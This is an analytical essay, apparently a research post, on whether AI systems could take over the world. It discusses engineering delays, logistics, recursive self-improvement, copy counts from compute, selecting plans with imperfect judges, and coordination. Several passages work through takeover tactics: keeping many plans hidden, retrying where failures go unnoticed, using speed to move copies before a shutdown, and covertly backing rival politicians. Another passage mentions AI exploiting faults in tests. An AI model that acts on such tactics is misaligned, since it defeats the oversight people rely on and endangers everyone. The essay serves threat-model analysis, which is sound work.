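Suppose that a project needs *n* rounds of design and testing, one after another. Each round takes *d* days to design something and *v* days to test it. The whole project takes

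T = n × (d + v) days.

If a project needs ten rounds of design and testing, with four weeks of design and three weeks of testing in each, it will take 490 days. An AI that cuts the design work to two days per round is 14 times as fast at that part, but the project still takes 230 days. Even if the AI designed everything instantly, testing would take 210 days. Testing time barely matters in software, where a test may take seconds, but it takes up most of the schedule in any field where a test takes a year.

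An AI could get around part of this limit by needing fewer rounds. If 35% of its designs work, it needs about three attempts, on average, to get a working one, whereas someone with a 10% success rate needs ten. It could also test many designs at once, as Anthropic did with its proteins. But parallel testing takes more money and laboratory space, and it doesn't help when the next design depends on the result of the last test. Anyone building a new kind of factory will constantly face such dependencies, because nobody can find the faults in the second machine on a production line until the first one works.

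Superhuman mathematical ability is only weak evidence of superhuman engineering ability. An AI with both would still have to build or borrow equipment and wait for it to produce results.

### Laboratories and robots

In the protein experiment, Claude did the work of a computational specialist, but people placed the orders and outside companies made the molecules. Another experiment Anthropic describes shows more precisely which delays AI can remove. A laboratory supplied raw files from two instruments that chemists use to identify a compound and measure its purity. Claude Opus 5 processed one file in 23 minutes and the other in 19, and calculated a purity of 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%.

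The laboratory's own report had arrived four days after the first measurement. Its chemists analyse one molecule at a time, and other work comes up in between. The instruments take only minutes, so AI could save most of those four days. But someone still had to prepare the sample and put it in the machine.

An AI with money might not need its own laboratory, because commercial laboratories take orders from customers they have never met. These laboratories can refuse suspicious orders, and AI developers can restrict what their models help with. Anthropic did not offer protein-design abilities in Claude Fable 5, its general-use model, because the same skills could help someone develop biological weapons. How much such help would achieve in practice is uncertain. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that good performance on science questions does not establish success in the laboratory. They recommend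 comparing people who use AI with similar people who use only ordinary sources.

Robots would matter more than laboratories to an AI that wanted to do without people. Students have built remote-controlled robots for around $20,000 that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal. A person steers them, so the demonstrations suggest that fairly cheap hardware could do a lot of useful work if an AI could control it as well as a person does. They don't show that an AI can, and cooking a meal is much easier than replacing a high-voltage transformer. No country's power grid or chip industry yet runs without human maintenance.

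### Technology instead of strategy

In 1898, at Omdurman in Sudan, a British and Egyptian army with machine guns and modern artillery killed more than 10,000 of its opponents and lost about 50 men. It did not need a brilliant battle plan. Some people expect an AI takeover to work in much the same way, because an AI that could invent weapons nobody else could counter would not need to outwit the world's generals.

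Bengio and colleagues make a related argument about bargaining. Two countries with nuclear weapons can keep the peace because each knows the other could destroy it. If one found a technology that let it destroy the other with near certainty, that balance would end. They fear the same would happen between people and a sufficiently advanced AI, and note that large imbalances of power have generally ended badly for the weaker side.

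This argument matters because engineering is easier to check than strategy. An AI under the human-level ceiling could win with the judgement of an ordinary officer if its technology was far enough ahead. Even an AI that is weak at strategy might win with a large enough lead, as in Lee's scenario, where such an AI builds self-replicating machines.

How large a lead would be enough? A simple model of combat from the engineer Frederick Lanchester gives a rough idea. When every fighter can aim at any opponent, the strength of a force is

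S = q × N²,

where *N* is the number of fighters and *q* is the effectiveness of each one. The number counts twice because a larger force both deals out more damage and spreads the damage it takes over more targets. By this formula, 1,000 robots would have to be 10,000 times as effective as ordinary soldiers, one for one, to match 100,000 of them. With 10,000 robots, each would need to be only 100 times as effective.

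The formula does not cover a weapon that the other side cannot fight at all, which is the case that worries people most. With any lesser weapon, an AI would need large numbers of machines as well as good ones. Germany had the first operational jet fighters and long-range ballistic missiles of the Second World War, but lost to countries that could build far more of everything else.

### The argument from logistics

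Before the battle of Omdurman, the British commander, Herbert Kitchener, built a railway across the desert to supply his army. People who doubt that AI could take over quickly emphasize this kind of preparation. A new weapon or robot needs materials, factories, spare parts and transport. Even someone who grants that an AI could eventually invent a way to do without human supply chains may expect it to need a year or more of real-world experiments first. The AI would then have to build what it had invented, and large factories are hard to hide. Throughout this time, people could notice what was happening and turn the AI off.

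One reply is a thought experiment in which everyone on Earth dies at once, leaving a single AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. It controls two robots and runs on one chip connected to a solar panel, so it doesn't need the electricity grid, which soon fails. Solar panels can last 30 years, and chips can last for decades if the robots keep them cool and free of dust. The robots build more robots from scrap and collect more chips and panels from empty houses and data centres, so that the AI can run more copies of itself.

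Such an AI would have a long time before it needed to make its own chips, and it could then use simpler methods than today's industry does. Chip makers print patterns with some of the most complicated machines in the world because they need to produce chips cheaply. An electron beam can draw equally fine patterns with much simpler equipment. This method is far too slow for a business, but an AI without competitors could fill warehouses with these machines and accept slow production.

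A sceptic can accept that an AI with its own power supply might rebuild industry in this way, though very slowly. But the thought experiment makes several assumptions that are far from true today. The leading AI models run on large numbers of chips, not one, and nobody has robots that can build copies of themselves from scrap. The story also starts after all human resistance has ended, which would be the hardest part for an AI to bring about. The thought experiment does show that an AI would not have to preserve the whole modern economy, only enough working hardware to last until it could make more.

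A stronger reply is that an AI would have no reason to build an industrial base from scratch. Joseph Stalin took control of the Soviet state without first building its railways and factories. Most successful coups likewise take over an organisation that already works and leave most of its staff in their jobs. An AI could gain influence over existing companies and governments, rely on current staff to keep the power stations running, and wait while people automated the economy. Once machines could do all the essential work, the AI would no longer need human cooperation.

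This reply seems right that logistics do not make takeover impossible. But waiting for automation would be slow, and speed was what made technology an attractive substitute for strategy. Stalin spent years making and breaking alliances, and an AI that waited for automation would need at least as much patience. An AI that was superhuman at engineering but lacked that patience could take over only if it got a decisive technology quickly and in secret, or if people built the machines for their own reasons and put it in charge of them.

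The logistics argument therefore depends on how long AI systems could keep running without human workers, and its strength will change as the economy does. If everyone stopped working for today's AI systems, most of the data centres would probably shut down within weeks. Power stations that can run unattended and robots that can repair other robots would lengthen that period.

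## Whether AI research could supply the missing skills

An AI that lacked a skill could try to build another AI that had it. The case for a human-level ceiling depends on AI continuing to get slow, unreliable feedback on strategy and persuasion, and on nobody finding a way round this. But AI research takes place on computers, and many experiments give results within hours. An AI that became very good at this research might discover how to train successors that learn strategy and persuasion from poor feedback. The process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones in turn, is called *recursive self-improvement*.

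The argument has four steps.

| Step | What a computer can check | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coding: AI writes the software that trains and runs models | Whether the software works and how fast it is | The hardest code still defeats AI |
| Automated experiments: AI decides what to try, tries it and interprets the result | Whether a change raised a score | AI may be a poor judge of which ideas are worth trying |
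| Better learning algorithms: AI finds methods that let models learn faster or from fewer examples | How well a model does on text and tasks it has not seen before | The gains may run out, or may appear only on tasks that resemble the tests |
| New skills: the successors become good at strategy and persuasion | Very little | They may have nothing to practise on |

Few people now doubt that AI can do most of the coding in AI research. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan doubt that it can yet choose and interpret experiments well. The writer Tom Reed expects AI to automate research but denies that this would quickly produce the missing skills.

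### Inside the AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. People still set the company's research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

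OpenAI's agents perform unevenly even on work a computer can grade. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they complete 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. They fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its research Claude does. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that the company took about 15,000 tasks from its July records and sorted them by type. Claude investigated how people and AI did each type, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's role. Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from below 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did none of the work entirely on its own. A company's AI is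 not an impartial judge of its own importance, but a constant bias would not explain such a large rise.

METR spent 11 weeks investigating whether this work was speeding up progress, and published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The doubling is a rough estimate, which ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the test scores, and falls to 1.4 if it includes other companies' models. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found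 most informative.

A twofold acceleration surprised some experts. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's own team had not expected a substantial speedup, and Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

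The rest of the work limits how much faster coding can speed up AI research. If researchers spend half their time writing code, software that writes it instantly can at most double their pace, unless AI also speeds up the other half. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has modelled this kind of bottleneck, though some colleagues disagree with Kwa's assumptions. METR's measurements also mainly cover tasks with clear answers. They are good evidence that AI helps build models that are better at such tasks, but they provide little evidence about whether the new models are better at strategy.

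### How much judgement AI research needs

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to be fairly sceptical about rapid AI self-improvement. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In November, he predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

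Progress in mathematics did a lot to change Patel's mind. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2026, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities.

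Patel thinks AI research needs this ability even less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand things, so a long list of minor theorems is of limited use to them. AI companies mostly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or a model more capable, so working through thousands of minor ideas could be worth a lot of money. Patel's example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models. Researchers already knew about attention, its central component, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier. A system that kept combining known ideas might have found it.

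Cindy Wu objected that people have to define a score before they can raise it, and that defining a good one is most of the work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answered that good scores already exist. Developers can measure how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how fast it learns an unfamiliar video game. They could also train a model only on writing from before 1700 and measure how quickly it worked out general relativity. Patel added that good learning methods usually work on tasks other than the one they were made for. The transformer, for example, was first used to translate text and later proved good at generating images.

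Such examples make it plausible that AI research could improve skills that nobody measures directly, but they do not show by how much. Patel agrees that today's AI is worse than people at almost everything, and mentions that GPT-6 cannot do a video editor's job even though it is better than GPT-3 at basically everything. Patel's forecast depends on automated research making as much progress in a single year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

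Some people accept that AI will automate current research but expect this to lead to a dead end. They think most work at AI companies consists of small variations on known techniques, and that AI could exhaust these quickly without producing a system with general skills, which would take a different approach. Even then, the result might be a very powerful research tool that people could use to look for that approach.

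### The papers that experts rejected

If AI research needs more judgement than Patel thinks, current agents are poorly equipped for it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, as part of CRUX, a project that gives AI long, realistic tasks. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents couldn't find the answers online. One question was about the personas that language models take on and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model have changed in character.

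Each question went to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, access to the web and separate funds for computing. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference referees would. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper scored 2 and the other scored 1, both clear rejections.

The reviewers found the initial ideas sensible and close to their own early approaches, but they criticized the work that followed. The agents used small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, drew conclusions that did not follow, and wrote so densely that the reviewers struggled to tell what mattered. One agent tried several methods of detecting a change from the model's internal signals. When these methods failed, it concluded that no such signal could work, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap".

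Records of the runs show how this happened. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected all six of its approaches within fourteen hours and never looked for a seventh, though it had 110 hours left. Both agents could ask for criticism from AI referees, which pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later raised. The agents' own referee never accepted a draft, but they added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

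The agents did all the engineering, however. They repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments, although most of the coauthors Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. Similarly, in an earlier CRUX trial, reported in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent developed and published a phone app almost entirely by itself.

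Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also answered the same questions themselves and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way on one of the questions, so the problem was probably not limited to Claude. But newer models have surpassed both, and the team could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited that model's abilities in AI research.

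The AI referees may matter more in the long run than the rejected papers. If a referee could reliably recognise good research, developers could use it to train agents, and open-ended research would become much more verifiable. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether their referees could do this, because the referees were given only bad papers and might have rejected good ones too. They also don't know how much of the progress at leading companies depends on open-ended research. If most of it comes from raising well-defined scores, agents with poor judgement could still speed up progress a great deal, especially if people chose the questions.

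### Is the gap growing?

Kapoor and colleagues cited this experiment when they wrote of a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks, but a single experiment can't show that the gap is growing. Naam offers some evidence that it is. Between June and October 2026, the length of research task that OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time rose much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's tests had predicted. Forecasting is evidence against a growing gap, since bots went from far behind professional forecasters to roughly level with them in about a year.

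The gap between scores on verifiable and open-ended tasks can widen while both scores rise, so a growing gap would not show that AI had stopped improving at open-ended work. There would be a human-level ceiling only if scores on open-ended tasks stopped rising. The rise in the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads suggests that this has not happened yet, at least in AI research.

Experts who follow the same evidence give different probabilities. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Neither considers the difference very large, and they agree that either figure is high enough to justify a serious plan.

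### The Goodhart Singularity

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that a data centre full of brilliant automated researchers, largely cut off from the economy, would get better at passing its own tests but would not learn to run a large company or design better military drones. This objection would hold even if Patel is right about AI research.

Reed starts from the claim that skill in most things requires practice. Models seem to get good at whatever their developers let them practise, which would explain why their abilities are so uneven. Reed cites a description by Mechanize, a company that builds practice tasks for AI, of an engineer spending a week on each task to fix one observed failure. This work would be unnecessary if skill carried over easily from one field to another.

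AI companies also lack the data that models would need to practise most skills. Because code is text, programmers have left a huge public record of their work itself, but for most other work people have left only descriptions and advice. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Claude can write persuasive advice about the card game Dominion but is not very good at playing it, and being able to predict every word of a president's biography would not enable a model to win an election.

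Reed thinks a more efficient learning algorithm would not solve this, because even an algorithm that needs a thousand times fewer examples is useless when there are no examples to learn from.

Reed doesn't think simulation can supply the missing examples either. Researchers who have never seen real success at a task can't tell whether their simulation rewards the right thing. They would also run into Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. This already happens in programming. By Reed's account, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a test that uses real software projects.

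A simple model shows how much a flawed test can mislead. Suppose that a score is the sum of real skill and an unrelated error, both normally distributed, with standard deviations *σ* and *τ*. If developers pick a model that scores *g* points above average, its expected advantage in real skill is

g × σ² / (σ² + τ²).

If the errors vary as much as real skill does, 10 points of a 20-point gain are real. If they vary three times as much, only two points are. Random errors therefore slow progress without stopping it. Reed worries about a worse case, in which the AI finds and exploits faults in the test, so its score can rise while its real skill stays the same or falls.

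Reed's other, more tentative reason comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Nobody knows exactly what millions of customers want until they choose between real products. The information doesn't exist beforehand, so even a perfect simulator couldn't produce it. Reed spends weeks planning for Twilight Imperium, a board game of about twelve hours, but the plans are worthless within minutes because the other players do something unexpected. Reed expects much the same to happen to an AI that improved itself in isolation and then tried to take over.

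Reed concludes that AI will need to be widely deployed before it can become superintelligent in most fields, but calls these claims "bombastic" and warns that they are suspiciously comforting.

The argument seems strongest for skills such as leading a political movement, where feedback is slow and opponents adapt. It is weaker for persuasion, because the trials described earlier show that developers can measure changes in paid volunteers' opinions within minutes. AI can also get plenty of forecasting practice on questions about the past. AI companies may therefore be able to train AI in some strategic skills without deploying it throughout the economy.

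### Two replies to Reed

One reply is that an AI would learn the missing skills by doing AI research. A project that lasts months requires a system to set goals, divide up a budget, notice dead ends and change course. The CRUX agents lacked these abilities, which are also needed to run a company or a political campaign. An AI that became superhuman at long, varied research projects would probably have learned something useful for both.

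This reply fits badly with Patel's claim that AI research needs little judgement. If agents can automate research by running thousands of small experiments, they may never learn to direct a long project well. If they do have to learn this, current agents are further from automating research than Patel's claim implies. Experiments also involve no adversary, so a researcher can learn a great deal about planning without learning to anticipate an enemy who is trying to spoil the plan.

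The more serious reply is that an AI would not need to know everything in advance if it could learn quickly. A new manager has never run that particular company, but improves within months. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, predicts in Planned Obsolescence that automated research will produce AI that learns new skills from orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need. Such an AI could start as a novice at politics and become competent after a modest amount of experience.

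Reed doubts that isolated researchers could develop such an algorithm, because they would need a wide range of real problems to compare versions. This is probably the weakest part of Reed's case, because learning speed is much easier to test than strategy. Developers can set aside a hundred unfamiliar games, programming languages and scientific puzzles, and measure how many attempts a model needs to master each. Success on these tests might not carry over to politics, but people's ability to learn carries over quite widely, so it is hard to dismiss the possibility that a model's would too.

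Even an AI that learned as much as possible from each result would have to wait for the results to arrive. A politician, for example, may see only ten elections in a career. One reader of Reed's essay extended the point to the period after a takeover, arguing that an AI that had wiped out humanity would be in a situation unlike anything in its training, with nobody left to learn from.

### Practice through deployment

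If Reed is right, a takeover is unlikely to come from an AI that has spent a year improving itself in secret. Such an AI would lack practice against real opponents, and its first serious mistakes could expose it. People would also have some warning, because they would see AI systems spreading through companies and governments first.

But the deployment that Reed considers necessary would give AI systems practice. By negotiating contracts, managing staff and advising ministers, they would learn how people respond to offers, pressure and lies. Barak and Edelman object that experience on the job provides too little data, but they were considering a single worker, who by their estimate reads two million tokens a year. If 500,000 copies of an AI each read that much, together they would read a trillion tokens a year, about as many as it takes to train a large model. Much of this would be routine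 email, and little of it would show which long-term decisions had been wise, but it would include far more negotiations than any person has seen.

Deployment would also give AI systems access to what they might want to seize. By the time they had practised running businesses and power stations, they would already be running many of them. Cotra is less sceptical than Reed but describes a similar path in Planned Obsolescence. She expects AI to take over research within a few years, then spread through mining, chip-making and power generation until people add nothing to any of them. At that stage, Cotra writes, every country would depend on a fully automated military, and taking over the world would be trivial for AI systems that wanted to. Reed and Cotra disagree about how much AI could learn before it spread through the economy, but in both accounts it would spread before it became most dangerous.

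Practice in ordinary business teaches an AI about customers and competitors, but gives it little experience of coups or of governments trying to shut it down. Military use would give it more relevant experience, and Ukraine already holds battlefield data that AI developers want. Developers can train on such records only if customers agree to share them. Reed thinks the companies and governments that hold this data have far more power over AI development than they realise.

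## Numbers and speed

In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that a huge population of AIs could defeat humanity by working together, even if none had better judgement than a skilled person. Bostrom's scenarios, by contrast, depend on an AI with superpowers. Karnofsky compares the AIs to a vast, fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. These people would be dangerous despite having no bodies here and being no cleverer than we are.

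The argument relies on the fact that training an AI takes far more computation than running it. Whoever trains the first human-level AI will therefore have enough hardware to run an enormous number of copies. Karnofsky's footnotes work out how many, for a system built in about 2036, using a report by Ajeya Cotra. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as multiplying two numbers. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ FLOP and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Dividing the first by the second gives

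10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years.

The computation used to train the system would therefore be enough to run 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky puts the world's working-age population at about 5 billion, so the copies would equal about 6% of it, which he rounds to a range of 5–10%. He expects the number of copies to grow quickly, because they could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on each chip.

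Karnofsky doesn't assume superhuman ability, but he does assume "human-like research and planning abilities". His argument therefore still holds if AI never exceeds human level, but not if it falls short of humans in research or planning. If the 300 million copies could write excellent software but not plan a campaign, their numbers would help only if they could somehow make up for the missing judgement.

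### The count in 2026

The same division gives a much smaller number for today's models. AI companies keep these figures secret, so the inputs are outsiders' estimates. In the discussion of *My picture of the present in AI*, one commenter estimates that Anthropic's Mythos took about 10²⁷ FLOP to train and uses 0.8 to 1.2 trillion of its parameters for each token. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives a similar training figure. Another commenter doubts that leading models use so large a share of their parameters at once. If they use a smaller share, each copy needs less compute and there could be more copies.

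Suppose that Mythos uses a trillion parameters per token, with two operations for each. A token then costs 2 × 10¹² FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* puts human thought at about 380 words a minute, or 8.3 tokens a second, so a copy that thought at this speed would need about 1.7 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. The division becomes

10²⁷ / (1.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 6 × 10¹³ seconds, or about 1.9 million years.

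That is 1.9 million copies for a year, or 0.04% of the working-age population. Copies don't sleep, so each could work the hours of about four full-time employees, but together they would still match less than 0.2% of the world's workers.

This is probably too generous, because AI often needs more words than a person to do the same job. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take people an hour. A person thinks the equivalent of about 30,000 tokens in that time. On such tasks, the count falls to between 60,000 and 600,000. Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that if developers reach human-level performance by letting a model compute for longer on each problem, the first human-level models will have less impact, because a model that costs 100 times as much to run can have only a hundredth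 as many copies.

AI companies have far more hardware than a single training run uses. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's chips for running models could supply about 7 million "digital workers" for the tasks AI can do, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Those chips were equivalent to 480,000 of Nvidia's H100s, a standard AI chip. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), five leading developers together used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025. At the same rate, that many chips could supply about 90 million workers, or nearly 2% of the world's working-age population. But the companies would have to stop using the chips for anything else, and Mythos is probably several times as expensive to run as GPT-5.

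Karnofsky's figure may not be many years away, however. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, it would rise from 10²⁷ to 10³⁰ FLOP in a little over four years. The number of copies would grow more slowly, because bigger models also take more computation to run. If developers train each model on an amount of text proportional to its size, the computation needed to train it grows with the square of its size, while the computation needed to run it grows only in proportion to its size. A thousandfold larger training run would then allow about 32 times as many copies, or 60 million.

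Chips are also scarce. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, about 40% of the world's supply, could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second with Kimi K2.6, a leading open model. The high figure is for short requests, and the low figure is for requests that come with a book's worth of material. Agents on long projects are closer to the low figure, at which the chips could run about 60 million copies at the speed of human thought. Epoch AI also estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year while supply grows 3.4-fold. An AI that diverted much of this capacity to its own plans would take it from paying customers, who would probably complain.

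Karnofsky doubts that running only a few copies of an AI would keep people safe. Much of the world's hardware would then be available to any AI that escaped, and it could hack or rent those machines and multiply with little competition.

### Picking the attempt that worked

Numbers could make up for poor judgement if an AI could try many things and keep whatever worked. Suppose that one attempt in 100 succeeds, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is

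1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 99.3%.

Suppose an AI makes 500 attempts at a task, each with a 1% chance of success. If the attempts are programs and the AI has a good set of tests, it can run all 500 and keep one that passes, so it will nearly always end up with a program that works. If the attempts are plans for winning a war, about five of the 500 will be good, but the AI has no way to tell which. If it picks one at random, it succeeds 1% of the time, however many plans it writes.

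Often an AI can judge its attempts to some extent. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, works out how much an imperfect judge is worth. Let *p* be the share of attempts that are good, *t* the chance that the judge approves a good one, and *f* the chance that it approves a bad one. If the AI makes plenty of attempts and picks at random from those the judge approves, its chance of picking a good one approaches

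p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f).

The table gives the result when one plan in 100 is good and the judge approves 90% of good plans.

| Share of bad plans the judge approves | Chance that the chosen plan is good |
|---|---|
| 90%, so its approval means nothing | 1% |
| 10% | 8% |
| 1% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 90% |

Even with a judge that is right nine times out of ten, the AI would still choose a bad plan eleven times out of twelve, because there are so many more bad plans to approve by mistake. Making more attempts doesn't change the odds that an approved plan is good. Only a better judge or better plans can raise them.

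An experiment in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) shows the same pattern. A small language model answered 512 school mathematics questions 32 times each. A single answer was right 21% of the time. Taking the most common of the 32 answers raised accuracy to 46%, and picking one with a perfect checker raised it to 77%. Picking with a judge that checked only whether the answer had the right layout left accuracy at 21%.

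Voting, which means taking the model's most common answer, needs no judge, but adding more attempts soon stops helping. Iyengar found that an older model's attempts at harder mathematics problems included a correct answer for 98% of the problems, but voting selected it for only about 43%. Bay and Yearick (2026) explain why in *When More Sampling Hurts*. As the number of attempts grows, the vote settles on the answer the model tends to give most often, so if that answer is wrong, more attempts make it more likely to win.

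Voting is even less suited to strategy, where several different plans might work. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) tested problems about cause and effect, many of which had more than one valid solution. For the trained models, the results of voting stopped improving after 16 attempts, while a program that checked each solution kept finding more correct ones. In a conflict, the most common plan might also be the easiest for opponents to guess.

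An AI could instead check a plan piece by piece. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that checking each step can provide information that checking the finished product does not. An AI planning a takeover could test an exploit on a copy of the target and confirm that a payment has arrived, but it could not test whether the government would surrender afterwards. Numbers would therefore give it excellent components, though the overall plan might still be bad.

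### When a failure gives the game away

The surest way to judge a plan is to carry it out. An AI can do this with a program and lose a few seconds if it fails, but it may get only one chance at a coup. Karnofsky compares AI systems waiting to take over with a population on the verge of revolt. Most would-be rebels avoid isolated, hopeless attacks and wait until they can act together. AI systems that waited in this way would stay hidden, but they would get no practice at taking over.

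How much an AI could gain from repeated attempts depends on how often failures expose it. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, that each failure exposes the AI with probability *d*, and that exposure ends the matter. An AI that keeps trying will eventually succeed with probability

p / (p + (1 − p) × d).

If an AI has a 1% chance of success per attempt and keeps trying until it succeeds or is exposed, it wins 1% of the time if every failure exposes it, 9% if one failure in ten does, and 50% if one in a hundred does. Many failed attempts to break into neglected servers would go unnoticed, so being able to make many attempts helps a great deal there, but people would notice a failed attempt to seize an army. An AI could therefore use trial and error to gather resources, but probably not for the final confrontation.

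Some people think even a fairly weak AI could pursue a thousand plans at once, because it has so much more working memory than a person. Human armies need a simple strategy that everybody can coordinate around, such as landing in northern France, but chess programs have a reputation for switching plans almost every move. An AI might have a separate plan for each country, and within each country it might help several rival politicians by phone, without revealing who it was or that it was also helping the others. It wouldn't have to know in advance which plans were good, because it could see which ones worked.

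One reply is that this argument assumes planning takes AI little effort, when today's agents are particularly weak at planning and recovering from setbacks. The first systems strong enough to be dangerous might need an unusual amount of effort to make good plans, and so plan less than people would. A defender of the thousand-plans argument had a much stronger AI in mind, but conceded that weaker ones would probably make the first takeover attempts.

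The reply fits what current agents do. The research agents in the CRUX trial, for instance, ran out of ideas with most of their time and money unspent. Even a better planner's thousand plans would not succeed or fail independently, since the discovery of one could lead investigators to the others. If each plan had only a 0.5% chance of exposing the AI, the chance that all thousand stayed secret would be 0.7%. The AI's best chance would be for people to mistake each discovered plan for an ordinary fraud or break-in and never connect them.

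### Thinking faster

With a fixed amount of hardware, a company can run many slow copies of an AI or fewer fast ones. The *Compute Forecast* for AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, predicted that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computers to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times the speed of human thought.

Services for ordinary customers are slower. In its study of chip supply, Epoch AI assumes that users expect at least 35 tokens a second, about four times the speed of human thought. But an AI running at that rate isn't necessarily four times as fast at its work. If it needs between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, it would take between 48 minutes and eight hours. To save much time, it would have to run faster, use fewer tokens or share the work among several copies.

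Speed, like numbers, is most useful where results come back quickly, because thinking faster does not shorten the wait for them, just as in engineering. If the other side in a negotiation took four weeks to reply, an AI that thought 50 times as fast as a person would still wait four weeks.

The AI could spend those four weeks thinking, which at 50 times human speed would give it almost four years of thought. This would help if the other side had only a few possible replies and the AI could prepare for each. But if the AI had to guess what a frightened government would do, extra thought would run into the same problem as extra attempts. The AI could produce more analysis without learning which parts were right.

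Speed is more useful when the AI does not have to wait for anyone. If officials took two days to agree to shut down a data centre, an AI that was 50 times as fast would have the equivalent of 100 days to write software, search for new exploits and move copies of itself elsewhere, but it could not get a factory built or a lorry across a continent any sooner. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts a similar imbalance in science, with physical research and development advancing proportionally less than digital work by the end of the decade.

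### Working together

Karnofsky doesn't specify how the copies would coordinate, beyond saying that they could, for example, email one another. Coordination may be harder than this suggests. A trading company that took on a thousand analysts overnight would have to decide who did what, in what order, and who could overrule whom. A thousand drones watching a city would be easier to manage, because each could do the same job in its own area.

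If every copy had to keep in touch with every other, *n* copies would need n(n − 1)/2 links, which is 190 for 20 copies and about 500 billion for a million. Organisations avoid this with managers. If each manager supervised ten others, a million workers would need six layers of management, and a misunderstanding near the top could spread to almost everybody below.

Wilson Lin of Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, ran into coordination problems while using hundreds of agents to build a web browser. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* recounts that all the agents at first had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file. Each had to lock the file while changing it, and some failed to unlock it, so twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three. Changing how the file worked removed some of the delay, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes,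 because none was responsible for the whole project.

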